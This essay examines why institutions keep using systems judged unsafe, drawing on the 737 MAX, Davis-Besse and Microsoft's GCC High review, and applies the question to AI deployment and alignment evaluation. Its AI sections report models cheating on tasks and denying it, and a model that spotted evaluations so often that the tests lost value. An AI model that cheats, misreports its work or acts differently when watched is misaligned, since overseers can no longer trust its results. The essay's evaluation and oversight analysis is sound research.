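# When Institutions Keep Using Systems They Have Judged Unsafe or Untrustworthy

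## What it means to keep using a system judged unsafe

Organisations sometimes keep using a technology after their own experts, or a regulator, have formally judged it unsafe. Airlines have flown a type of aircraft with a known fault. Governments have kept sensitive files on computer services that their reviewers could not vouch for, and telephone companies have run networks on equipment that their governments wanted removed. The same situation now arises with AI, because companies test models for unintended behaviour before and after people start to depend on them.

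An *adverse finding* is a formal judgement, by a body with standing to make it, that a system is unsafe, compromised or impossible to verify. *Continued reliance* is the use of a system for real work after those responsible for it know of such a finding. Neither term implies that anyone has behaved badly. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its only scanner may do more harm by switching it off than by using it carefully until a replacement arrives, though continued use is harder to justify if a second scanner is available.

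### Three conditions

For a case to count, an adverse finding must exist, the people responsible must know of it, and real use must go on anyway.

A system counts as judged unsafe only if a body set up to make that judgement has made a finding, such as a safety board's written report that a valve is dangerous. Rumour, general unease and one engineer's dislike of the valve are not enough. The body can be part of the organisation, for example a test team that a company set up for this purpose.

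Continued reliance requires knowledge, so cases where nobody in charge knew of the problem don't count. In those cases inspection or communication failed, and that is what needs fixing. Concealment is harder to classify because some parties know and others don't. If a manufacturer hides a fault in a system that it also runs itself, its own use is continued reliance, but its customers' use is not, because they don't know about the fault.

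Testing a system does not count as real use. A crew that flies an aircraft over empty desert to reproduce a fault has not put it back in service. The line is less clear with AI, because developers often test a model and work with it during the same weeks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes companies running their newest models internally for weeks or months of testing and refinement before any public release. An employee who has such a model write code that the company will keep is using it, even if the official test period has not ended.

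Continued use while the finding is openly disputed is also a separate matter. If two competent bodies have examined a system and reached opposite conclusions, an operator who keeps using it may simply believe the more favourable one. The case becomes continued reliance once the body with authority to settle the dispute upholds the finding, or once the operator stops contesting it and gives other reasons for carrying on, such as cost, schedule or the lack of an alternative.

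### Four kinds of finding

Findings differ in what they assert, and the difference decides how much a repair could achieve.

The simplest kind of finding is a proved defect, where investigators can name the fault and show how it does harm. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, flight software could force the nose down because of one faulty sensor. This is the most convenient finding for anyone who hopes to keep the system, because they know what to repair and can test whether the repair worked.

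An estimated risk does not set a clear target for repairs. Engineers might put the chance of a flood overtopping a dam at, say, one in fifty over the next decade, even if nothing in the dam is broken. Raising the wall lowers the chance but doesn't bring it to zero, so somebody still has to decide what chance is acceptable, which is not an engineering question.

Sometimes reviewers cannot tell whether a system is safe. US government reviewers lacked the documents they needed to judge the security of Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive official data. Such a system may be sound. Patching it achieves little, because the reviewers lack evidence, which only access, documents and tests can supply. AI developers have had the same problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies tested new models in 2025 and could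 not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

A system is hardest to fix when the problem is distrust of its supplier. US regulators object to Huawei's telecoms equipment largely because of the company's ties to the Chinese state. A software update from Huawei cannot resolve that objection, because it comes from the same company. The buyer can reduce the supplier's control, for instance by having someone else inspect every update, or buy from another supplier.

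Findings often mix these kinds, and institutions can easily respond to the wrong one. For example, a regulator that treats missing evidence as a defect will ask for a patch and receive it without learning anything more about the system.

### Between full use and removal

Institutions usually have options other than continuing to use a system unchanged or switching it off. The table lists the main responses and gives one form each could take for an AI model.

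| Response | What it changes | Example with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Users learn of the danger; the system stays as it is | A notice to customers about a known misbehaviour |
| Restriction | Some users or uses lose access | A ban on high-stakes applications, or a cap on requests per hour |
| Repair | The maker alters the system | Further training, or a filter on outputs |
| Monitoring | Someone watches for the fault during use | Automated checks of the model's activity logs |
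| Conditional authorisation | An authority approves the system despite known gaps, with fixes or reports due later | Approval for one department, with new tests due in three months |
| Phase-out | An authority sets an end date and permits use until then | Notice that a version will close on a set day |
| Suspension | Use stops until someone clears the system | A halt pending independent review |
| Removal | Use ends altogether | Withdrawal from the market, or deletion |

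A warning, restriction, repair or extra check is an *interim measure* when it lets use continue while the defect remains. A *waiver* is a written decision to set a safety requirement aside for a given use or period, and it need not change the system at all. The table is ordered only roughly by severity, because a tight restriction imposed tomorrow may protect more people than a phase-out that permits ten more years of use.

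Much of the AI column draws on *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which borrows from how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. It describes how developers can combine measures and aim them at particular users. In one hypothetical scenario, a company discovers that people are using its model to run political destabilisation campaigns. It cuts the number of requests each customer may make per hour but exempts emergency services and energy firms that it has approved in advance. AI developers also have an option with few parallels in heavy engineering, the *rollback*, which keeps the service running by replacing the deployed model with an earlier version. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and *Deployment corrections* allows for cases where a developer would have to pull several versions because it could not be sure.

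All of this assumes that the developer still controls access. Once a company has published a model's files for anyone to download, it can issue warnings but enforce almost nothing. How long a model has been in use also matters. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that companies will be as willing to pull a model that many other products depend on.

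### Who judges, who decides, who operates, who is harmed

One group may judge a system, another decide whether it stays in use, a third operate it, and a fourth suffer if it fails. In commercial aviation, a regulator can both judge an aircraft and ground it, airlines operate it, and passengers and crew are aboard when it fails. The airline bears the cost of grounding, while the passengers, who bear most of the danger, often have no say and may never have heard of the finding.

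People who judge the safety of AI systems often work on terms set by the developer. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of the dangers of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They also expect different terms in future. I would count this in the review's favour, but even an unused veto is a drawback, because outsiders cannot tell how Anthropic would have responded to an unwelcome review.

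Even an independent government body can judge a system without being able to decide whether it stays in use. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five leading models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute does not license models, so the companies that make them and the customers who use them had to decide what to do about the result.

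### Models, deployment and internal deployment

An AI *model* is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the strengths of a vast number of internal connections, called weights, until the outputs fit the training objective. Because developers do not write the model's behaviour rule by rule, there is seldom a faulty line of code to find and replace. To fix a problem, they usually train the model further and then test whether its behaviour has changed.

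An AI *system* is the product built around one or more models. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An *agent* is an AI that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, for example by creating files, using websites or delegating work to other agents.

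*Deployment* means making a system available for its intended use. This includes *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the practice, found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. A model can be deployed internally whether or not the public can also use it. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before launching it.

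The internal version of a model may also be more dangerous than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Companies may also give internal models powers no customer would get, such as changing experimental code or launching the training of other models. Customers, journalists and competitors see none of this, and regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist. The developer then judges whether the system is safe, decides whether to use it, and operates it, while some of the possible harm falls on people outside the company.

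### What an alignment evaluation measures

An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it could gain by not doing so. A capability test, by contrast, measures what a model can do. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) is a typical alignment evaluation. It tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, acceptance of correction, and scheming. The scenarios included conflicting instructions, simulated tools, and conversations in which the pressure rose turn by turn. Other AI models scored the behaviour, and the researchers checked those scores against human ratings. Even the best performers had gaps in particular categories.

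Such tests seldom give a plain pass or fail, partly because a model may behave well on one run and badly on the next, so testers count how often it misbehaves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If real work resembled the test, the two models would cheat on about 8 and 80 of every thousand tasks, respectively. Whether 8 is tolerable depends on what the tasks are and whether anyone checks the work.

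However, real work may differ from the test. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same surrounding software raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged. A bare model's score is therefore weak evidence about a product built on it, and a customer's version could be better or worse than the one the evaluators tested.

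Some models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude 4.6 by the evaluation firm Apollo Research. The model remarked so often that it was being evaluated that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of actual alignment. Further training might well improve the score without showing whether the model was better aligned or just better at spotting tests.

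Developers therefore judge safety by combining test results with other evidence. Delaney and colleagues recommend a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, which need not amount to proof. Evidence about a model's inclinations can include traps that appear to give it a chance to misbehave unobserved, records of misbehaviour in daily use, and studies of its internal workings. Developers express their conclusions as degrees of risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that the company's deployed models would take autonomous actions contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". The two documents cover slightly different outcomes, so the change in wording is weak evidence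 of a trend.

A *flagged model* is one about which an evaluation, monitor or incident has produced an adverse finding. A cheating rate of 8% becomes an adverse finding only when someone with authority judges it too high for the work in question. The developer often makes that judgment, and it also earns money from the model's continued use.

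## Weighing the danger of continued use against the cost of removal

An organisation that learns its system is unsafe faces two possible bills. Carrying on may lead to an accident, while stopping costs money and service straight away. Over a given period, carrying on is cheaper for whoever decides when:

> accident rate × period × loss × share borne < switching cost + lost service

The accident rate is the number of accidents a year that the defect would cause. The loss is the value of everything one accident would destroy, including a money value for lives. The share borne is the part of that loss that the decision-maker bears, rather than customers, insurers or bystanders. Lost service is counted separately from the other costs of switching because it grows with the length of the stoppage.

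Suppose an inspector finds that the lock on a ferry's bow door is wearing out and puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% a year. Such an accident would cost $200 million. A new lock will take six months to arrive. The company could lay the ferry up until then, which would cost $300,000 in cancellation and berthing charges and $900,000 in lost fares.

Over six months the expected loss is 2% × ½ × $200 million, or $2 million. If the company would bear a quarter of that, sailing has an expected cost of $500,000 and stopping costs $1.2 million, so it sails. In the table, one or two of the numbers change at a time.

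| Case | Accident rate per year | Period | Share borne | Expected loss to the company | Cost of stopping | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 6 months | 25% | $0.5m | $1.2m | Sail |
| Company bears the whole loss | 2% | 6 months | 100% | $2.0m | $1.2m | Stop |
| Whole loss, lock arrives sooner | 2% | 1 month | 100% | $0.33m | $0.45m | Sail |
| Higher accident rate | 10% | 6 months | 25% | $2.5m | $1.2m | Stop |

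The ship is equally dangerous in the first two rows, which differ only in how the loss is divided. The company's choice changes once it bears more than 60% of the loss. Regulators exist partly to decide as if the company bore the whole loss. However, a regulator doesn't pay for accidents or shutdowns itself, and it can expect blame both for an accident and for a needless shutdown.

A longer wait for the lock increases both the expected loss from sailing and the fares lost by stopping. A company that bore the whole loss should sail if the lock will arrive within about seven weeks, and otherwise stop at once. A company that bears a quarter of it faces an expected loss of about $83,000 a month and earns $150,000 in fares, so stopping never saves it money, however long the wait. This is one way a temporary arrangement can last for years, even without the rise in switching costs that tends to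 come as more people depend on a system.

The estimated accident rate may also be wrong. In the starting case, the choice flips at a rate of 4.8% a year, only 2.4 times the inspector's estimate, and estimates of rare accidents are seldom that precise. The decision should also use the average of all the rates that might be true, weighted by probability, rather than the most likely rate. If the inspector is 90% confident in the 2% figure but allows a 10% chance that the real rate is 30%, the average is 4.8%, which removes the case for sailing even though the most likely rate is still 2%.

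### The case for carrying on

Stopping often carries risks of its own, which the calculation so far leaves out. The formula should use the difference between the accident rate of the faulty system and that of whatever people would use instead. Passengers who cannot take the ferry may drive, which can also be dangerous, or the company might charter another vessel with a crew that doesn't know the route. If the chartered ship has an accident rate of 1.5% a year, switching lowers the annual rate by only half a percentage point, worth $500,000 over six months. If chartering cost as much as laying up, even a company that bore the whole loss would then do better to keep its own ship sailing.

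A rushed replacement can be worse than the original, as Boeing's repair of the 737 MAX shows. The main record of the repair is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In November 2018 a Boeing official told airline pilots that new flight software would take "maybe six weeks-ish". Fourteen months later, the revised software stopped both flight computers on a test aircraft from starting properly, a fault that had not shown up in simulators. In April 2020 Boeing said it had to correct two further problems, one of which could have moved the aircraft's tail surface without a command from the pilots. If airlines had installed a version finished in six weeks, they might have introduced several unknown faults while fixing the one they knew about.

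In the longer term, removing a system immediately after every adverse finding would also give organisations a strong reason not to look for faults.

I find these arguments persuasive, but they support continued use only where someone has compared the alternatives. That comparison requires estimating both the harm from the defect and the harm from removal, and an operator who wants to keep using the system has an incentive to overestimate the harm from removal.

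### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered passenger service in May 2017. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could force the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counteract it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

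Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual. In an emergency directive on 7 November, the FAA warned that a bad sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands, and it directed crews to an existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", a tail surface that moves without a command. FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft of the directive, but the agency removed the name. It later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the cues in an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training.

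The FAA had already decided that the permanent fix was a redesign, so the directive was an interim measure. The fleet's safety depended on whether the directive would work until the redesign was ready.

On 3 December the agency completed a risk analysis using its standard method for aircraft already in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that the FAA uses this method to judge whether a condition is unsafe and to choose a remedy. The agency projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. It must issue at least a directive when the projected figure exceeds 0.02. The agency assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and have a life of about 30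 years, and that, with the directive in force, 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly.

An FAA review board in Seattle considered the analysis on 11 December. The board's form, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) reproduced in a hearing record, lists possible "impact with terrain" among the consequences of taking no action and records that Boeing had also classed the matter as a safety issue. This was an adverse finding, but it is less clear which senior FAA officials knew of it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told investigators that he was not familiar with the details, and the FAA refused to tell the committee who else had known of the analysis.

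The aircraft kept flying, and the FAA expected a repair by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 new aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the world fleet to 387, including 74 with US airlines. In February, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two congressional leaders as a "one-off".

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA said its review "provides no basis to order grounding". The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two aircraft, one laid over the other, and described a part from the wreckage that showed the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS could operate. Bahrami told the acting head of the agency that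 they needed to ground the fleet, and they did so at three that afternoon.

### How fifteen crashes could look like a small risk

Fifteen crashes may sound like an overwhelming reason to ground an aircraft. The committee spread them evenly and described the result as one fatal accident every two years. But the projection was for a fleet about twelve times the size of the one then flying, and most of the crashes lay decades ahead. The following scaling is the author's own arithmetic, not the FAA's:

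1. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years. Dividing by 15.4 gives one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years.
2. A fleet of 387 aircraft flying for the eight months from December to July accumulates 258 aircraft-years.
3. The expected number of crashes before the repair is 258 ÷ 9,350, or about 0.028. That is a chance of roughly 1 in 36.

This estimate is rough. A real fleet takes years to reach full size, so there would be fewer aircraft-years to divide by and the risk per aircraft would be higher. If the fleet averaged half of 4,800 over the 30 years, the chance would double to about 1 in 18.

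This calculation uses the lower figure and sets the share borne at 100%. The FAA's projection implies about 190 deaths per crash. At $10 million a life, plus the aircraft, a crash would cost about $2 billion, so a 1-in-36 chance of one has an expected cost of about $55 million. Spread over 387 aircraft for eight months, that is about $18,000 per aircraft per month. Grounding a new jet costs an airline far more than that. On these numbers, even a decider who bore the whole loss would keep the aircraft flying.

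The answer depends almost entirely on how often crews are assumed to fail when MCAS misfires. If one crew in 100 fails, and each failure means a crash, then 0.028 expected crashes imply about 2.8 misfires before the repair. With the same number of misfires, a different crew failure rate would give a very different number of expected crashes.

| Crews who fail to recover | Expected crashes before the repair | Chance of at least one |
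|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.028 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.4 | 75% |

At one failure in two, the danger costs about $900,000 per aircraft per month, and grounding looks much more sensible.

There was already evidence against the optimistic figure. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, although FAA guidance assumed a reaction within four seconds. The pilot called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the episode in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. The Lion Air crew had also faced several alarms at once, which makes a fault harder to recognise.

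The figure of 1 in 100 may have been little more than a convention. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he chose the same number for a different analysis after asking several FAA pilots, getting wildly different answers, and settling on something near the middle. The National Academies found that the FAA's method did not fully account for uncertainty when comparing its results with the agency's risk thresholds. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers, so the basis for the figure in that analysis remains unknown.

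The FAA could have tested whether pilots could cope by putting 20 ordinary airline crews in a simulator and triggering the fault without warning. Two or more failures would have had less than a 2% chance if 99% of crews could cope, but would have been almost certain if half could not. Boeing and the FAA did schedule simulator tests, for the training that would accompany the revised software, on 13 March 2019, the day the aircraft was grounded.

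The estimate of how long the repair would take was also wrong. It went from six weeks to eight months, and the aircraft was still grounded in September 2020, although regulators may have demanded more of the repair after a second crash than they would have after one. The FAA could also have taken a step between full use and grounding by halting deliveries until the repair was ready. This would have kept the number of exposed aircraft from growing without removing any that were already in service.

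### The FAA's defence

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the grounding, told Congress in December 2019 that "immediate aggressive action was being taken" after the first crash, referring to the directive (Aerospace America, 2019). He said elsewhere that the December analysis was meant to help determine how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. Boeing said the FAA's review board had considered the directive and the company's own guidance sufficient until the software changed, and that its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's.

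Bahrami defended the reliance on crews, telling investigators that pilots are part of the system and that regulators count on them to handle many kinds of failure. Dickson also said at the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. He later acknowledged in written answers, however, that the agency had known a faulty sensor reading had led MCAS to push the nose down.

I think the defence is partly right. The lifetime projection did not predict a crash that winter, and using it to set a deadline for repairs was reasonable. Critics who quote the fifteen crashes as if they were imminent misread it. But the defence rests on the assumption that the directive worked, which was the point in doubt. On the FAA's own figures, the chance of another crash by 10 March was only about 1 in 100. A badly wrong estimate explains the crash much better than bad luck does. *FAA analysis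 predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (Koenig, 2019) reports that Dickson declined to call the decision a mistake but conceded that it "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve".

### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a regulator accepted a much shorter period of continued use, and no accident followed. The case is still troubling because the regulator had assessed the wrong danger.

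In 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in some of the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole. In August the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. Inspection meant shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. According to Ideastream's radio report *Regulating the NRC* (2002), only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not inspected their nozzles by late autumn.

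The NRC had good reason to suspect cracks. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit agency, notes that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. In September NRC staff judged that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and later concluded that it probably failed that one too.

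The staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. The NRC memo that accompanied the final text said the order would be unnecessary if the company committed to shut down and inspect by 31 December. At the end of November, the agency told FirstEnergy the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to bring the shutdown forward to 16 February, lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days.

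These concessions may have achieved little. One NRC official told GAO that they were "window dressing", because a slightly cooler reactor would barely slow a crack's growth over seven weeks. NRC staff thought a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the deal they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant, and used FirstEnergy's estimate that such an accident would damage the core 1 time in 370. Multiplying the two gives a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. The NRC put the chance for the seven extra weeks at 1 in 200,000, although scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives something closer to 1 in 140,000.

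If a severe accident cost $100 billion, an illustrative figure, a 1-in-200,000 chance of one would represent an expected loss of $500,000. An early shutdown could easily cost more. The NRC's own guidance was stricter than this comparison. For a temporary relaxation of safety requirements, it treated any risk above 1 in 2 million as unacceptable, and the estimated risk was ten times that limit. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

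The estimate also left out the danger of corrosion. Cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat through steel. NRC staff apparently believed that any leaking water would flash into steam and leave harmless deposits, though the agency knew that French plants had found corrosion from such leaks. The agency had recognised the possibility in a 1994 internal memo but concluded that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had not analysed the uncertainty in its estimate, and thought that doing so would have shown the estimate to be of questionable value.

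Davis-Besse shut down in February as agreed. On 7 March workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's six-inch-thick steel lid. Acid had eaten down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant did not get permission to restart until March 2004.

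### The dispute over the decision

The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the decision "in large part". Meserve (2003), the agency's chairman, rejected this on behalf of the whole commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, which quotes the inspector general's findings and answers them one by one. He writes that the relevant experts had agreed unanimously that nozzle cracks posed no significant safety concern before mid-February, and that the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. He also points out that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He calls it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to condemn the decision because of corrosion that nobody knew about at the time.

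Meserve is right that the prediction about cracks held up, and hindsight makes the decision hard to judge fairly. But a correct prediction about one way the reactor could fail did not establish that it was safe to run. The corrosion had not been discovered, but it was known to be possible. The unanimity is also less impressive than it sounds, because GAO reports that some staff were concerned about continued operation, though none told managers that the cracking was likely to be extensive enough to eject a nozzle. One official said he had favoured a December shutdown because the data could not establish that the risk was low enough.

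The money question is harder to resolve because the NRC had not documented its deliberations. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the inspector general's conclusion. The agency sent FirstEnergy its assessment a year after the decision, and Meserve conceded that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner. The NRC (2004) later complained that GAO's draft report lacked balance, but the missing records made it difficult for outsiders to show that the decision was sound.

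The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. The inspector general said that the NRC had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant down. Meserve denied this, and the draft order partly supports him, because it rested on a potentially hazardous condition rather than a proven leak. But GAO found that the agency had ruled out ordering a shutdown for a breach of the no-leak rule because it lacked direct proof that Davis-Besse was leaking, which it could get only by shutting the reactor down and looking. Requiring the regulator to prove danger favours continued operation when the evidence is available only after a shutdown. A shutdown would be more likely if the operator had to prove safety instead.

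## How widespread use makes a distrusted system hard to refuse

The NRC's decision on Davis-Besse affected a single reactor. But some systems spread while reviewers are still examining them, and each new user adds to the disruption a refusal would cause.

When a review is slow, the authority might reasonably let organisations use the system in the meantime. One large organisation does its own checks and starts using it. Others take this as a sign that the system is sound and check less carefully. They move their files to it, train their staff and connect other software, which makes the system harder to replace. By the time the reviewers reach a conclusion, a refusal would hurt the organisations the review is meant to protect.

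### Lock-in

Economists speak of *lock-in* when users stay with a product because leaving costs too much, even though they would choose differently if they were starting afresh. The economist W. Brian Arthur published a well-known model of it in 1989. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Each has a personal preference, but each also gains something from every earlier buyer who made the same choice, because a popular product attracts trained staff and compatible software. A buyer who prefers A will still choose B once

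> (users of B − users of A) × gain per fellow user > value of the preference for A

Suppose the preference is worth $100,000 and each fellow user adds $5,000. Once B leads by more than 20 users, even people who prefer A will choose B, so its lead keeps growing. The winner may be whichever product happened to attract more early buyers. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, objected that markets seldom stay stuck with a clearly worse product, because the owner of a better one can profit by helping customers switch. That works only if customers can tell which product is better, and few can inspect the security of a cloud service.

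Adopting a system can also reverse the decision about whether to use it, even when nobody has learned anything new about it. Suppose an agency expects security gaps in a new service to cost it $3 million over five years, while the service would save it $1 million. The agency should decline the service. But if it has already moved its files there and moving them out would cost $5 million, it should stay, because leaving would avoid a $3 million loss but cost $6 million, including the lost savings.

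With ten such agencies the figures become $30 million and $60 million, so the balance is the same. The number of users matters mainly because it affects the reviewer. A refusal would disrupt all ten agencies at once, and everyone would know who caused it, but if it prevented a breach, people might never find out.

### The review of Microsoft's GCC High

The US government uses the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to vet cloud services, which keep a customer's data in the supplier's data centres. The Obama administration created FedRAMP so that one security review could serve every agency. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reconstructed the program's review of Microsoft's GCC High from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some spoke anonymously, but the documents support the main steps in its account.

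FedRAMP's small team could not keep up with applications, so many agencies reviewed products against its standards themselves and began using them before FedRAMP had finished. The Justice Department did this with GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the service in early 2020, and the department soon deployed it throughout the organization. Her approval also put GCC High, marked "in process", on FedRAMP's public marketplace, where other agencies could see it. FedRAMP received the application that April.

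The reviewers quickly noticed that data flow diagrams were missing. These diagrams show how information travels between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, the reviewers could not tell whether an intruder who intercepted the data could read it. Microsoft said that drawing a diagram for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers agreed to start with email. Months later the company sent a paper that described its encryption strategy but left out where encryption happened.

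Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, said that FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings, so something was always missing. He may have a point, though FedRAMP did give Microsoft a template. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said the problem was that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled for years to map products built on decades-old code.

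The outside assessments did little to fill the gap. Under FedRAMP, a supplier hires and pays the firm that assesses its product. Because assessors might hesitate to criticise a client, FedRAMP encouraged them to raise concerns privately with its reviewers. According to a former reviewer, two of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, did so in 2020, admitting that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and stands by its recommendation of GCC High. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors should record such problems as formal findings. If the reviewer's account is right, agencies that read only the official assessment got a more favourable view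 of the product than FedRAMP did.

In 2023 Chinese state hackers stole emails from a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorised. The White House asked for a briefing, and Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, left believing it would support him in holding Microsoft to the same standard as other suppliers. That October he ended the engagement over GCC High and told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions without obtaining the diagrams. Those hours equal about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, but FedRAMP had spread them over three and a half years, so use of GCC High was bound to spread before the review was finished.

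### Why FedRAMP authorised it anyway

Microsoft and the Justice Department met FedRAMP that December. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended. If FedRAMP refused and hackers later broke in, the blame would fall on the department officials who had approved the service. Leaving GCC High would also be expensive and technically difficult, and the department regarded the cloud as an improvement on the government's old data centres. Rogers maintains that FedRAMP improperly dismissed her staff's extensive evaluations. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions about GCC High.

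Other agencies had meanwhile taken the Justice Department's approval as a signal that GCC High met federal standards. Microsoft had also sold it to defence companies such as Boeing on the basis that it met the FedRAMP standards the Pentagon required of its contractors' cloud services. With the review stalled, some contractors feared for their contracts, and Pentagon officials rang FedRAMP to ask what was happening. Contractors could also be reassured without authorisation, because a Pentagon policy covered services that lacked it. *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (Salmon, 2024) explained how contractors could request Microsoft's evidence under that policy.

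In the summer of 2024 a new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and tried to examine other evidence. The team got through only two of the many services in GCC High, but it found fundamental problems in those, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

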